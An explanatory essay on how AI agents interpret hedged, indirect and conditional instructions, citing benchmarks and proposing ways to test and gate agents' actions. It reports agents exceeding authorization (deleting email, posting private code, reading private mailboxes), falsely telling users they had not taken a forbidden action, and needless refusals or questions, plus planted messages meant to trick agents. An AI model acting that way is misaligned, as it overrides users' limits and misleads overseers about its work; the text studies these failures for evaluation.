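The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle studied speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising, asking and ordering. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) applies Austin and Searle's theory to the messages people send to ChatGPT. Searle separated the content of a speech act from its force. "Delete the old logs" and "Could you delete the old logs?" have the same content. The first is a direct request because it is phrased as an order and has the force of one, while the second is indirect because it is phrased as a question but usually has the force of a request.

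On the usual account, a hearer gets from the question to the request roughly like this:

1. Taken literally, the speaker wants to know whether I am able to delete the logs.
2. They already know that I am, so a "yes" would tell them nothing.
3. People who want something done often start by raising whether the other person can do it.
4. So the speaker probably wants me to delete the logs.

An agent can't interpret hedges and questions from a list of phrases alone, because the same words can mean different things in different contexts. "Could you delete the old logs?" can be a request, but if the agent has just reported that the folder is read-only, it may well be a question about the agent's permissions. "Maybe delete the March logs too?" is probably an order if it comes from the person in charge of the server, and a suggestion if it comes from a colleague who has no say over the logs. "If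 possible" is only politeness in "Could you delete these, if possible?", but in "Delete these by noon, if possible" it gives the agent permission to be late.

People soften requests to each other because a request is an imposition. Šekrst and Karlić argue that a chatbot has no social standing to protect, so politeness toward it serves no purpose. They compared 1,000 prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Indirect requests rose from 34.3% to 41.7% of all requests, but not because users had become more polite. Among indirect requests, questions like "Can you translate this song?" fell from 24.8% to 12.4%, while sentence fragments and pasted text with no instruction grew from 23.8% to 40.0%. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. ChatGPT also gained many users over those two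 years, so individual people may not have changed their habits. Either way, a system that acts only on explicit orders would fail to act on many users' requests.

### What indirect wording does to agents

In *Lost in the Request* (October 2026), Chen, Dutt and colleagues measured how much work email assistants leave undone. They had one language model rewrite the same requests in ten styles and a second model check that each version still asked for the same thing, then compared the results with those for the original wording. One test consisted of questions about an email archive. In the other two, ToolTalk and WorkBench, an agent had to carry out tasks with tools. The table shows the change in GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate, in percentage points, for half of the styles.

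| Style | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (success rate) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | −3.0 | −4.7 | −1.9 |

Indirect wording was the only style that clearly lowered the score on all three tests. It also lowered the scores of the two other models that Chen and colleagues ran on ToolTalk, by 19.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 14.3 for Kimi K2.6.

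The agents mostly failed by leaving out required actions. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that the three models made fell by 7 to 17 percentage points with indirect or formal wording, while the rate of incorrect actions didn't change significantly. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which GPT-5.6 Terra made no tool call from 0.4% to 12.2% and lowered the share with unwanted side effects from 8.9% to 4.8%. With indirect wording, the model usually made tool calls, but they matched the required ones less well.

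Formal requests caused the same trouble as indirect ones, probably because formal English uses many hedges. The instructions for the formal rewrites recommended openings such as "I wanted to check" and "Would you be able to let me know". The formal versions usually kept the verb that named the action, but often moved it into a subordinate clause. The indirect versions dropped that verb in 16% to 40% of cases.

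The indirect style also goes beyond polite questions to include stating a wish, giving only the reason for a request, and remarking that some detail is missing. Some of these hints might leave a human assistant unsure whether to act. Two of the researchers judged 120 of the rewritten requests and agreed in every case on whether the rewrite preserved the original intent, but they knew the study's purpose. The 22-point drop therefore probably overstates the effect of a simple "could you".

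Coding agents seem less sensitive to style. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) rewrote formal bug reports and feature requests in the casual style of real users. Most of the originals describe a problem without ordering anyone to fix it, whereas real users give orders more often. With the information held constant, the change in style made no significant difference to any of the four models tested. But leaving out how the program should behave lowered the success rate on bugs by 8.0 points on average. An agent in a test like this can hardly doubt that somebody wants a fix, while the email agents had to recognize the request itself, which hedges make harder.

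Sometimes the literal reading is the right one. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting best practices* gives "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" as an example of an ineffective prompt, because Claude may respond with suggestions when the user wanted edits. The guide recommends "Change this function" instead. But "suggest" states the request rather than hedging it, and only "Can you" is there for politeness. The user whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email had also asked it to "suggest" deletions, and she wanted only suggestions.

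### "Must", "should" and "only if necessary"

If hedges can make an agent do too little, strong words might have the opposite effect. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether models treat words such as "must", "should" and "have to" as signs of an obligation. They took everyday statements that impose no duty, added one of these words, and asked six models whether each sentence expressed an obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences as obligations without the added word and 98% with it. For the other five models, the share rose from 0–4% to 54–96%.

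People responded to these words too, but less automatically. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear obligation), their average rating of such sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. People presumably recognized that a sentence like "you should have an umbrella when it rains" gives advice rather than imposing an obligation.

An agent with the same habit might take "we should probably delete these at some point" as an order. Park and colleagues didn't test that. Their models, which date from 2024, only labelled sentences, and a model could reasonably answer that a sentence with "must" in it expresses an obligation, however silly. Some more recent practical support comes from Anthropic, which warns developers that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may use a tool too often if the prompt contains emphatic wording like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...".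 It recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead. The cautious-sounding "If in doubt, use" a tool can also cause overuse, according to its guide.

Vague conditions may instead have no effect. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models tasks that ranged from trivial, such as a small sum, to impossible without a tool, such as a question about an invented event. They varied a single instruction about when to use tools.

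| Instruction | Effect on tool calls |
|---|---|
| Tool use is mandatory | The strongest push toward using tools |
| No instruction | Many needless calls, even on easy tasks |
| Only if necessary | Almost the same as no instruction |
| Tools are expensive, use them sparingly | Fewer calls, including ones the model needed |
| Do not use any tools | The strongest push against using them |

The word "sparingly" acted as a general discouragement from making calls, but the models evidently didn't treat "only if necessary" as a test to apply to each task. When Qwen3 4B made fewer calls under this instruction, its accuracy fell by 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones for each call it cut per task. Llama 3.3 70B made up to half a call fewer per task and lost almost no accuracy.

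The models' internal activity did reflect which tasks called for a tool. A simple classifier that read this activity before the models answered could tell these tasks from the others with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Sun and colleagues used the classifier to start each reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", the models made 38% fewer tool calls and lost only 1.7% of their accuracy. This resembles the car-wash experiments, in which a model could detect a constraint and still not act on it.

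"If necessary" is also one of the easier vague conditions because it depends on what the model can do, whereas "if it makes sense" depends on what the user is trying to achieve. Deleting the old logs makes sense if the disk is filling up and nobody reads them, but not if an engineer uses them to compare this month's errors with last year's. The agent can't simply look up the answer. The user has in effect left part of the decision to the agent, which can decide well only if it knows what the deletion is for. If it doesn't know, it can replace the vague condition with a definite one and check that with the user: "I'd delete the logs over 90 days old that nobody has opened this year. Is that what you had in mind?"

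### How often agents go beyond what the user authorized

Misreading a suggestion as an order is one way for an agent to exceed its authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a test called AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents do this for any reason. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped, and varied them to produce 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and software. Each task comes with three things:

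- the user's instruction
- criteria for completing it
- a list of actions that the user didn't authorize.

In one task, the user asks an agent to work out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the fix, but it oversteps by posting some of the user's private code in a forum reply.

Nothing in the simulated environment blocks the unauthorized action, and the agent can always finish the task without it. Each task also includes some pressure to overstep. For example, the instruction may be vague about where to stop, an old instruction may still seem to apply, or the permitted route may take more steps than a shortcut. In some tasks, a planted message is meant to trick the agent. A language model plays the user, who answers questions and refuses unauthorized proposals but never gives a warning unprompted.

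Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task. The overall rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both differences are statistically significant, though not large.

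Two other comparisons used matched pairs of tasks. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorized action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be chance. They overstepped more under ordinary pressures, such as a convenient shortcut (23.5%), than when a planted message tried to trick them (17.6%). This may be because developers have trained models to resist such tricks.

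The 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday use, because every task contains a temptation to overstep. It could also be too low for these tasks, since only the listed actions count. Runs were limited to five minutes. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary how tentatively users phrased their instructions, so the results don't show how much of the overstepping comes from hedges.

### Agents that asked first

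Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6% of runs where they did not. The table lists these rates by model.

| Model and effort | Runs in which it asked | Overstepped after asking or before it | Overstepped without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 36% | 13.6% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 51% | 11.3% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 40% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
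| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 51% | 14.7% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 9% | 2.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 8% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| GLM 5.3, low | 26% | 21.6% | 25.0% |
| GLM 5.3, high | 34% | 16.0% | 26.8% |

This correlation doesn't show that asking prevented anything, because the agents chose when to ask. If a task's limits are easy to notice, an agent may be more likely both to ask about them and to respect them, and the question itself might make no difference. Zhang and colleagues found that the association remained after they adjusted for model, harness, effort level and subject area, but they didn't adjust for how noticeable the limits were in each task.

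Timing also complicates the comparison. In 214 (68.4%) of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked only after its first unauthorized action. Most of these runs count toward the 14.0%, although a question can't prevent what the agent has already done. The comparison might therefore understate the value of asking in time. The simulated user was also unusually easy to consult, because it always replied, had clear preferences and never tired of questions. A real user who has approved 30 requests may approve the next one without reading it. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers need to study real users before anyone treats the association as a benefit of asking.

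### Whether more capable models overstep more

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that gradually take more access than a task needs. Each of the 648 tasks in its Authorization Drift Benchmark has a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that isn't allowed. In one example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but it also reads private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Among the 13 models tested, those that completed more tasks also drifted more.

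| Models | Tasks completed | Runs with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Three Llama models | 27–63% | 3–17% |
| Three Mistral models and MiniMax-M2.7 | 71–83% | 24–39% |
| Five Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90–93% | 43–61% |

The capable models didn't have to drift to succeed. On 86% of the tasks, at least one run finished the job without drifting. The most common drift was collecting more data than the task required, usually in the first half of a run.

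Part of the pattern may arise because the temptations appear in the results of earlier, permitted steps, so models that get stuck early never reach them. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3% of runs, but it also completed only 27% of the tasks. Similarly, when Qwen3.6 35B ran in a harness that plans first and then executes, its drift fell from 61% to 8%, but its success rate in the runs without drift fell from 94% to 23%. Size alone doesn't predict drift. The largest Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, had a drift rate of 43%, compared with 45% for the one with four billion.

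In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, the completion rate and the rate of overstepping were unrelated across 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. But nearly all of them completed more than 80% of the tasks, so the test had no weak models to compare with the strong ones. The two benchmarks together suggest that a model has to be fairly capable before it gets far enough to overstep, and that greater capability beyond this point doesn't make it more careful.

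The drift figures don't show how often agents drift in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, and half of those runs used Qwen3.6 35B, the model with the highest drift rate. When a reviewer checked 20 of the tasks by hand, the permitted route was workable in only 70% of them. The limits also come partly from unwritten professional norms, and some users might be happy for an agent to look up a customer's history before writing to that customer.

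### Two defaults for unclear requests

When context doesn't settle whether a hedged sentence is an order, an agent needs a default. It could infer what the user probably wants and go ahead, or do only what the user clearly asked for.

One argument for going ahead is that many requests are indirect. Half of the task prompts in the 2025 ChatGPT sample didn't name the action. A user who writes "the March report still has the old logo" to an agent that edits documents wants a new logo, and having to say so would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. In the email study, users whose indirect requests were taken literally got a fluent reply, but the work didn't get done. A wrong guess also often does little damage, because the user can reverse an edit, while every question takes up some of the user's attention.

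The case for holding back rests on permission as well as the risk of damage, because a good guess about what someone wants isn't permission to do it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user, Emily, who asks for suggestions about her inbox and finds that the agent has already archived and deleted some messages. She has lost nothing important, but she can no longer rely on the agent to stop where she told it to, and at work she might have to answer for what it does. Wrongly holding back is also easier to correct than wrongly acting, since the user can say "yes, go ahead" in a few seconds but may not find out about an action they didn't want. The agents in both benchmarks often misjudged what they were allowed to do, which is a reason not to trust their guesses about intent.

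Anthropic offers developers sample prompts that make Claude either act or advise by default. One tells Claude to implement changes rather than only suggest them and, if the user's intent is unclear, to "infer the most useful likely action and proceed". The other tells it not to change files "unless clearly instructed to make changes" and to respond to ambiguous requests with information and recommendations. A user who types "Could you clean this up?" may therefore get an edited file from one product and a list of ideas from another, even if both run the same model. The user usually can't see which default the developer chose.

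The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). "As appropriate" is a vague condition, so the model has to judge when a question is worth asking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

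The best compromise is probably to let the default depend on the action, as the safety prompt in the first section did by requiring confirmation for destructive steps. Anthropic offers a similar sample prompt that also has Claude ask before sending messages. For payments, Anthropic recommends a stricter rule: Claude prepares the payment but leaves a person to release it, even if someone clearly orders Claude to send it or says they have approved it. Developers whose agents are supposed to send payments can omit this rule.

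An agent that asks only before destructive actions would read a manager's mailbox without asking, because reading changes no files. But it can't undo having read the messages. Reading private information outside the task was the most common kind of drift in Cao and colleagues' tests. A sensible default would therefore require a clear request before the agent reads such information, much as it would before a deletion.

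If an administrator writes "Maybe we should delete the old logs?", the agent can list the files, check their ages and look up the legal holds before asking for a decision, since this work is useful whatever the administrator decides. It can then reply, "212 logs are over 90 days old and not on hold. Shall I delete them?" If the administrator meant the question as an order, they lose only the time it takes to type "yes". They can also set the default themselves, for example by writing, "If I sound unsure, show me what you'd do and wait."

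## How to test whether an agent respects conditions

Suppose an agent deletes 20 old log files, none of which was on legal hold. It may have checked for holds, or it may delete any file it is given. To find out which, a tester has to change whether the condition is met, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

### Building matched cases

A test based on the administrator's instruction can start with a single 200-day-old log file. The tester prepares several copies of the same folder, with the same file name, tools and surrounding text. They differ only in what the agent can learn about a hold:

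- The prompt states that the file is not on hold.
- The prompt states that the file is on hold.
- The prompt leaves this out, but the agent can look it up in the register.
- The prompt leaves this out and the register is offline, so the agent can't find out.

The look-up case needs two versions, one with a hold in the register and one without. If the register never showed a hold, an agent that deleted everything without checking it would get the right result every time.

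The tester then phrases the guard in several ways. "Ask me if you can't tell" follows each of the first four wordings in the table.

| Wording | Known: no hold | Known: hold | Register settles it | No way to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it unless it is on legal hold. | Delete | Keep | Look, then delete or keep | Ask |
| Delete it if it is not on legal hold. | Delete | Keep | Look, then delete or keep | Ask |
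| Delete it only if it is not on legal hold. | Delete, or ask whether to | Keep | Look, then delete or keep | Ask |
| Once you know it is not on legal hold, delete it. | Delete | Keep | Look, then delete or keep | Ask |
| Don't delete it if it is on legal hold. | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Taken strictly, neither the "only if" wording nor the last one orders a deletion, which is why their rows differ from the others.

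Five wordings and five copies make 25 cases per file. The tester should repeat the design with other tasks, such as refunds and server restarts, and add decoys, such as a hold on a different file. Tian and colleagues' file lists and the scenario pairs in *The Model Says Walk* follow the same principle.

Testing an agent on pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature can reveal a weakness that agreement with human labels hides. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, including 48 such pairs, which differ in, for example, whether the user asked for the action. Three people labelled what the agent should do. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that only looks for certain words and phrases. It agreed with the labels 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models tested. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs,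 while the models' behavior moved in the expected direction in 22 to 34 of them.

The agent should also carry out the task, not just say what it would do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission 47.5% of the time when it judged a proposed action, but 4.2% of the time when it had to do the same tasks with tools. All ten models asked less often when they acted. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a questionnaire is evidently a poor substitute for a simulated task. One model's rate of acting also varied by 52.5 points across equivalent ways of posing the question.

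### Why testing one side misleads

Imagine two agents that have each worked through many true and false cases.

| | Deletes when the condition is true | Deletes when it is false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Agent B | 99% | 50% | 0.49 |

B does slightly better than A when the condition is true, but it also deletes half of the files it should keep. The deletion rate when the condition is true minus the rate when it is false measures how well an agent separates the cases, and A scores clearly higher. An agent that ignores the condition scores zero, whether it always deletes, never deletes or chooses at random. AGENTIF, which scored conditional requirements only when the condition held, could not have revealed B's weakness.

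Comparing total mistakes can also favor B. In a folder with 380 clear files and 20 held ones, A would wrongly keep 19 files and wrongly delete 4, for a total of 23 mistakes. B would wrongly keep about 4 and wrongly delete 10, for a total of about 14. A is still better if wrongly deleting a file is more than about 2.5 times as bad as wrongly keeping one, as it surely is for files on legal hold.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair, but a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools makes acting wrong on the other. On average, 17 models passed 80.6% of the tasks on which they should act and 59.1% of those on which they should hold back. Gemini 3 Flash passed 91.7% and 43.6% respectively, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%. A test with only tasks on which agents should act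 would have put Gemini 3 Flash 15 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7.

In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) studied the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of how well models use tools. Half of its multi-turn tasks leave out something the model needs at one point, such as which stock to buy, so the model should ask for it. But the official scorer skips that point. Each of these tasks has a twin that includes the missing information, and Liu and Han scored 223 such pairs themselves.

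They then told GPT-5.4 to act without asking. It acted on 97.8% of the complete requests, up from 83.4%, but held back on only 65.9% of the incomplete ones, down from 78.0%. The average of these two rates hardly changed. The model's official scores still rose by between 13.5 and 23.5 points, so tuning an agent to this leaderboard would train it to guess when a request is incomplete.

Testing only cases where the condition is false misleads in the other direction, because an agent that completes few tasks of any kind can seem to respect conditions. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) used four versions of each task, varying whether it looked risky and whether the agent was allowed to do it. GPT-5.5 avoided 99.5% of the forbidden actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. SmolLM3-3B, a small model, avoided 78.7% of the forbidden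 actions, but could complete only 4.6% of the permitted tasks.

Subtracting the share of forbidden actions taken from the share of permitted tasks completed can also hide which errors an agent makes. A version of Qwen3.8-27B labelled "Uncensored" completed 90.2% of the risky-looking permitted tasks and took 33.6% of the routine-looking forbidden actions. Kimi K3 completed 58.7% and took 0.5%. The differences are nearly equal, at about 0.57 and 0.58, although the Qwen model took far more forbidden actions. A tester should therefore report both rates and weigh each kind of error by the harm it does.

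### Scoring questions

A test that records only whether the agent deleted the file cannot distinguish an agent that asks a helpful question from one that silently does nothing. In 17.8% of the runs in which Liu and colleagues' agents should have held back, they did so but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. An administrator might take such silence to mean that the job was done.

Pochampally therefore separates four responses: acting, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact, and refusing. "May I delete this permanently?" and "Which of the two reports do you mean?" need different answers. In Pochampally's test, when the agent simply asked for permission and was told "Yes, go ahead with that action", it acted in 97.5% of cases. When it also asked for information and got the same reply, it acted in 75.0% of cases, presumably because a yes didn't supply that information.

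The tester also has to check whether the agent's questions were necessary, because an agent can ask too little even when most of its questions are unnecessary. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, the agent can infer some details from the user's history but can get others only by asking. Even the best agent asked for just 44.3% of the details it could get only by asking. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, only 24% of 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with the requirements.

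The decoy hold is worth including because mentioning a legal hold may itself prompt needless questions. When Pochampally gave three models explicit written rules, each model's accuracy, averaged over cases where it should act and cases where it should ask, was at least 97.3%. All six mistakes were unnecessary questions, triggered by details about legal holds or reviews that were irrelevant under the rule.

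Another language model usually plays the user and answers the agent's questions, and it can make mistakes. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, a test of voice agents, had to rerun 12.0% of the conversations they checked because the simulated user had made mistakes. Without such a check, these mistakes are counted as the agent's failures.

### Scoring the outcome and the trace

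Anand and colleagues pointed out that outcome scoring can't show whether the agent checked before acting, because it uses only the final state, such as the files left in the folder. Trace scoring can show this by checking, for each deletion, whether the agent had already looked up that file and found no hold.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to extract rules from an agent's prompt and check traces against them. In the paper's main example, an airline customer with seven reservations asked an agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent canceled the right two, so it got a perfect score on τ²-bench, the customer-service test, but AgentPex scored it 85 out of 100. The agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade, and had remarked that the new itinerary "makes more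 sense" despite a ban on subjective comments. It had also skipped a final check of the reservations, which AgentPex counted as part of the task.

Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with a perfect outcome, 48 contained at least one violation. Most of these violations may have harmed no one. Combining a message with a tool call accounted for 449 of 723 violations. But AgentPex also found that o4-mini sometimes changed customers' accounts without verifying who they were. Guards on consequential actions need their own score, because a total that counts all violations equally would make such a breach hard to notice among hundreds of trivial ones.

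In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found a similar problem in three newer models. Between 27% and 78% of the models' runs counted as successes on the earlier τ-bench included a violation, such as breaking a policy or misreporting data to the customer.

Trace checks can also miss errors. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which tests agents that manage customer records, describes a run in which an agent charged a customer twice for the same purchase. The agent passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order. The error was visible only in the final state, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

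The agent's own report is the least reliable evidence of whether it respected a condition. In 115 of Liu and colleagues' runs, the agent took the action it should have avoided and then told the user it had not taken it. A test based only on the final message would have passed these runs. Comparing the message with the tool calls caught 98 of them, and the other 17 involved tasks with no forbidden tool call to look for.

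### Duties left undone

An agent that does nothing never performs a forbidden action, so it would pass a test that checks only for forbidden actions. Banerjee and colleagues measured how much this matters on the 165 of their tasks that include a prohibition. Sixteen systems attempted each task once, for a total of 2,640 trials. The systems passed every check on forbidden actions, forbidden details and protected records in 91.2% of the trials, but they passed all the checks in only 66.8%. In 24.4% of the trials, they respected the prohibitions but failed at something else they had to do.

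Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it recognized the rule, because it got stuck, or because the harness never offered it the tool. They count a forbidden call even if the tool rejects it, so at least a blocked attempt isn't mistaken for restraint.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) sorts runs into three groups: violated, correct, and "clean but not correct". It separately lists runs without a usable answer, because leaving them out would favor a model that refuses to start hard tasks.

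The step an agent fails to take can itself be a safety measure. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) examined coding agents whose programs worked but might not be secure. GLM-5.3 omitted a necessary safety step in 56.92% of the runs and did something forbidden in 30.00%. In one example of an omission, another model added a "Remember me" option to a website's login but no check on the server to reject expired sessions. A language model labelled the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but omissions were more common than forbidden actions for both models studied.

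Missing steps are also hard for automatic monitors to find. Feng and colleagues collected 120 traces with missing safety steps and 120 without, and had engineers check the labels. The best of 14 existing models found only 48.97% of the missing steps. A model the researchers trained for this purpose found 57.52%.

Checking is easier if the tester lists the agent's duties in advance. For the log files, the list would include looking up each old file whose status the prompt leaves open, deleting those that clearly qualify and asking about the doubtful ones. After the session, a program can search the trace for each item. An agent that kept all 400 files and asked nothing would pass every check for wrongful deletion but fail most of the items on this list.

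### How many trials are enough

If an agent handles each guarded step correctly 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 30 steps without a breach is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to handle each step correctly about 99.65% of the time.

Showing that an agent is this reliable takes many trials. If a tester sees no breaches in 300 independent trials, the true breach rate could still be about 1%, since an agent with that rate would have no breaches in 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After *n* trials without a breach, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To support the 99.65% figure, the tester would need about 850 trials without a breach. Only trials in which the agent could have committed the breach count, so adding files without holds doesn't help.

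Large differences are much easier to detect. With just 50 false cases for each agent, the 30-point gap between A and B would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but failures tend to cluster on the same tasks. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed an average of 85.53% of the tasks over three rounds. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have passed about 63% of the tasks all three times. It passed 78.2% all three times, so it was repeatedly failing some of the same tasks. Similarly, GPT-5 passed 79% of the trials in Cao and colleagues' retail tests and passed 58% of the tasks all four times, compared with the 39% expected if trials were independent.

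Running the same case again therefore adds less evidence than running a new one. Suppose the 300 trials were ten files tested 30 times each. If the agent always treats a given file the same way, the 300 trials amount to only ten, and a breach rate as high as 26% remains plausible. For this reason, *Unfinished-Bench* bases its margins of error on its 97 scenarios rather than on individual runs.

Repeated runs still help measure how much an agent's behavior varies. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes this variation from uncertainty about the overall score. The variation can be large. For a typical system in Bogavelli and colleagues' tests, the share of scenarios it handled accurately at least once was 44 percentage points higher than the share it handled accurately every time.

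Steps within a session aren't independent either. In Tian and colleagues' study, agents copied their own earlier decisions. With a 2% breach rate at each of 30 steps, anywhere from 40% to 98% of sessions could be free of breaches. It would be 40% if no session had more than one breach, and 98% if every session with a breach had one at all 30 steps. A tester who wants to know how often an agent gets through 400 log files safely therefore has to run it on long lists of files, not just single ones.

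### When people read the instruction differently

The table of right responses works because the wordings are fairly clear. "Back up the folder and delete the old copies if the disk is full" may have no single right reading, and a tester who picks one will mark some reasonable behavior as wrong.

Pochampally's three annotators agreed unanimously on 79 of the 156 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and gave three different answers on the other seven. The majority answer could also be a questionable standard. In 12 scenarios, the user had asked for something narrower than the proposed action, such as reviewing a calendar rather than changing it. The majority still favored acting in eight of them. The models almost never did, and scoring by majority would penalize them for this caution.

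It is better to ask many people and keep the whole distribution of their answers. If 70 out of 100 readers think that only the deletion depends on the disk, a model should predict a 70–30 split. One that predicts 100–0 is overconfident, but it would get a perfect score if the tester recorded only the majority answer. Pochampally scores models against vote shares in this way, but three annotators are too few to distinguish a 70% majority from a 60% one. With 100 readers, the margin of error is about nine points.

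An agent shouldn't match its actions to the split among readers. If 30% of them think an instruction orders a deletion, the agent shouldn't delete the files in 30% of its runs. The tester can instead ask the readers which actions they would accept. Nearly all of them might accept an agent that only makes the backup and says so, even if they disagree about what the instruction means. A few might strongly object to a deletion, and the score should reflect how much it would harm them.

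### Mistakes by model judges

Testers often use a language model to judge traces because people can't read thousands of them. When breaches are rare, even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent commits a breach in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the judge catches 90% of breaches but also flags 5% of clean runs. It will flag 18 real breaches and 49 clean runs, so the breach rate will appear to be 6.7% instead of 2%. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this by calculating (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5), which gives 2%.

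To measure a judge's error rates, people need to check both flagged and unflagged runs. When annotators checked 13 violations flagged by AgentPex's judge, all 13 were real, but with so few checks, up to about a fifth of its flags could still be wrong. The annotators checked only two results in which the judge had found no violation, too few to show how many violations it misses.

Published agreement figures can also make scoring look more reliable than it is. Yang and colleagues report that human and automatic scores for helpfulness were within one point of each other in 91.0% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, and a single point can separate a pass from a fail. *Unfinished-Bench*'s judge labelled 21 runs twice and gave the same label on 86% to 100% of items, which shows that its labels are consistent but not that they are correct.

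Checking calls with a program avoids some of these errors but introduces others. In Pochampally's tests, a program that required every detail of a tool call to match accepted only 600 of 1,011 calls. Two reviewers examined a sample and estimated that about 95% of the calls did what was intended, and most of the mismatches were differences in formatting.

For the log files, a program can reliably check whether the agent opened the register before deleting a file and whether that file was on hold. It would be less reliable at checking whether a question like "Should I go ahead with the billing one?" refers to the right file. The tester can reasonably use a model judge for that, as long as they also read a sample of the questions.

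## Turning written conditions into rules a program can check

A harness can check before each deletion whether the agent has looked the file up in the register, and stop the call if it hasn't. Someone first translates the written guard into a formal rule. A gate, which is a program outside the model, then tests every tool call against the rule before the call runs. If the call breaks the rule, the gate returns an error and the agent has to do something else. The model may still misread or forget the instruction, but the gate stops it from acting on the mistake.

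### From the sentence to a rule

The administrator's instruction was "Delete the log files older than 90 days unless they are on legal hold, and ask me if you can't tell." A gate has access only to tool calls and recorded facts, so the translation has to use those:

1. "Delete" becomes a list of calls. It includes the delete tool, and also any tool that could overwrite a log.
2. Each condition needs a fact and a source for it. A file's age comes from the file system, its hold status from the register, and approval from the administrator's own messages. The agent's statements don't count as facts.
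3. "Older than 90 days" becomes a test of the recorded age.
4. "Unless they are on legal hold" becomes a test of the register's answer for that file.
5. "Ask me if you can't tell" becomes a block on deleting a doubtful file until the administrator approves it.

The resulting rule allows delete(*f*) only if file *f* is over 90 days old and either the register shows no hold on *f*, or the register is unclear and the administrator has approved deleting *f*.

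Step 4 involves an easily missed choice, which *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) explains. If the agent never checked the register, a rule that forbids deletion when the register shows a hold allows the call, while a rule that requires the register to show no hold blocks it. The administrator needs the second rule, although "unless" sounds more like the first.

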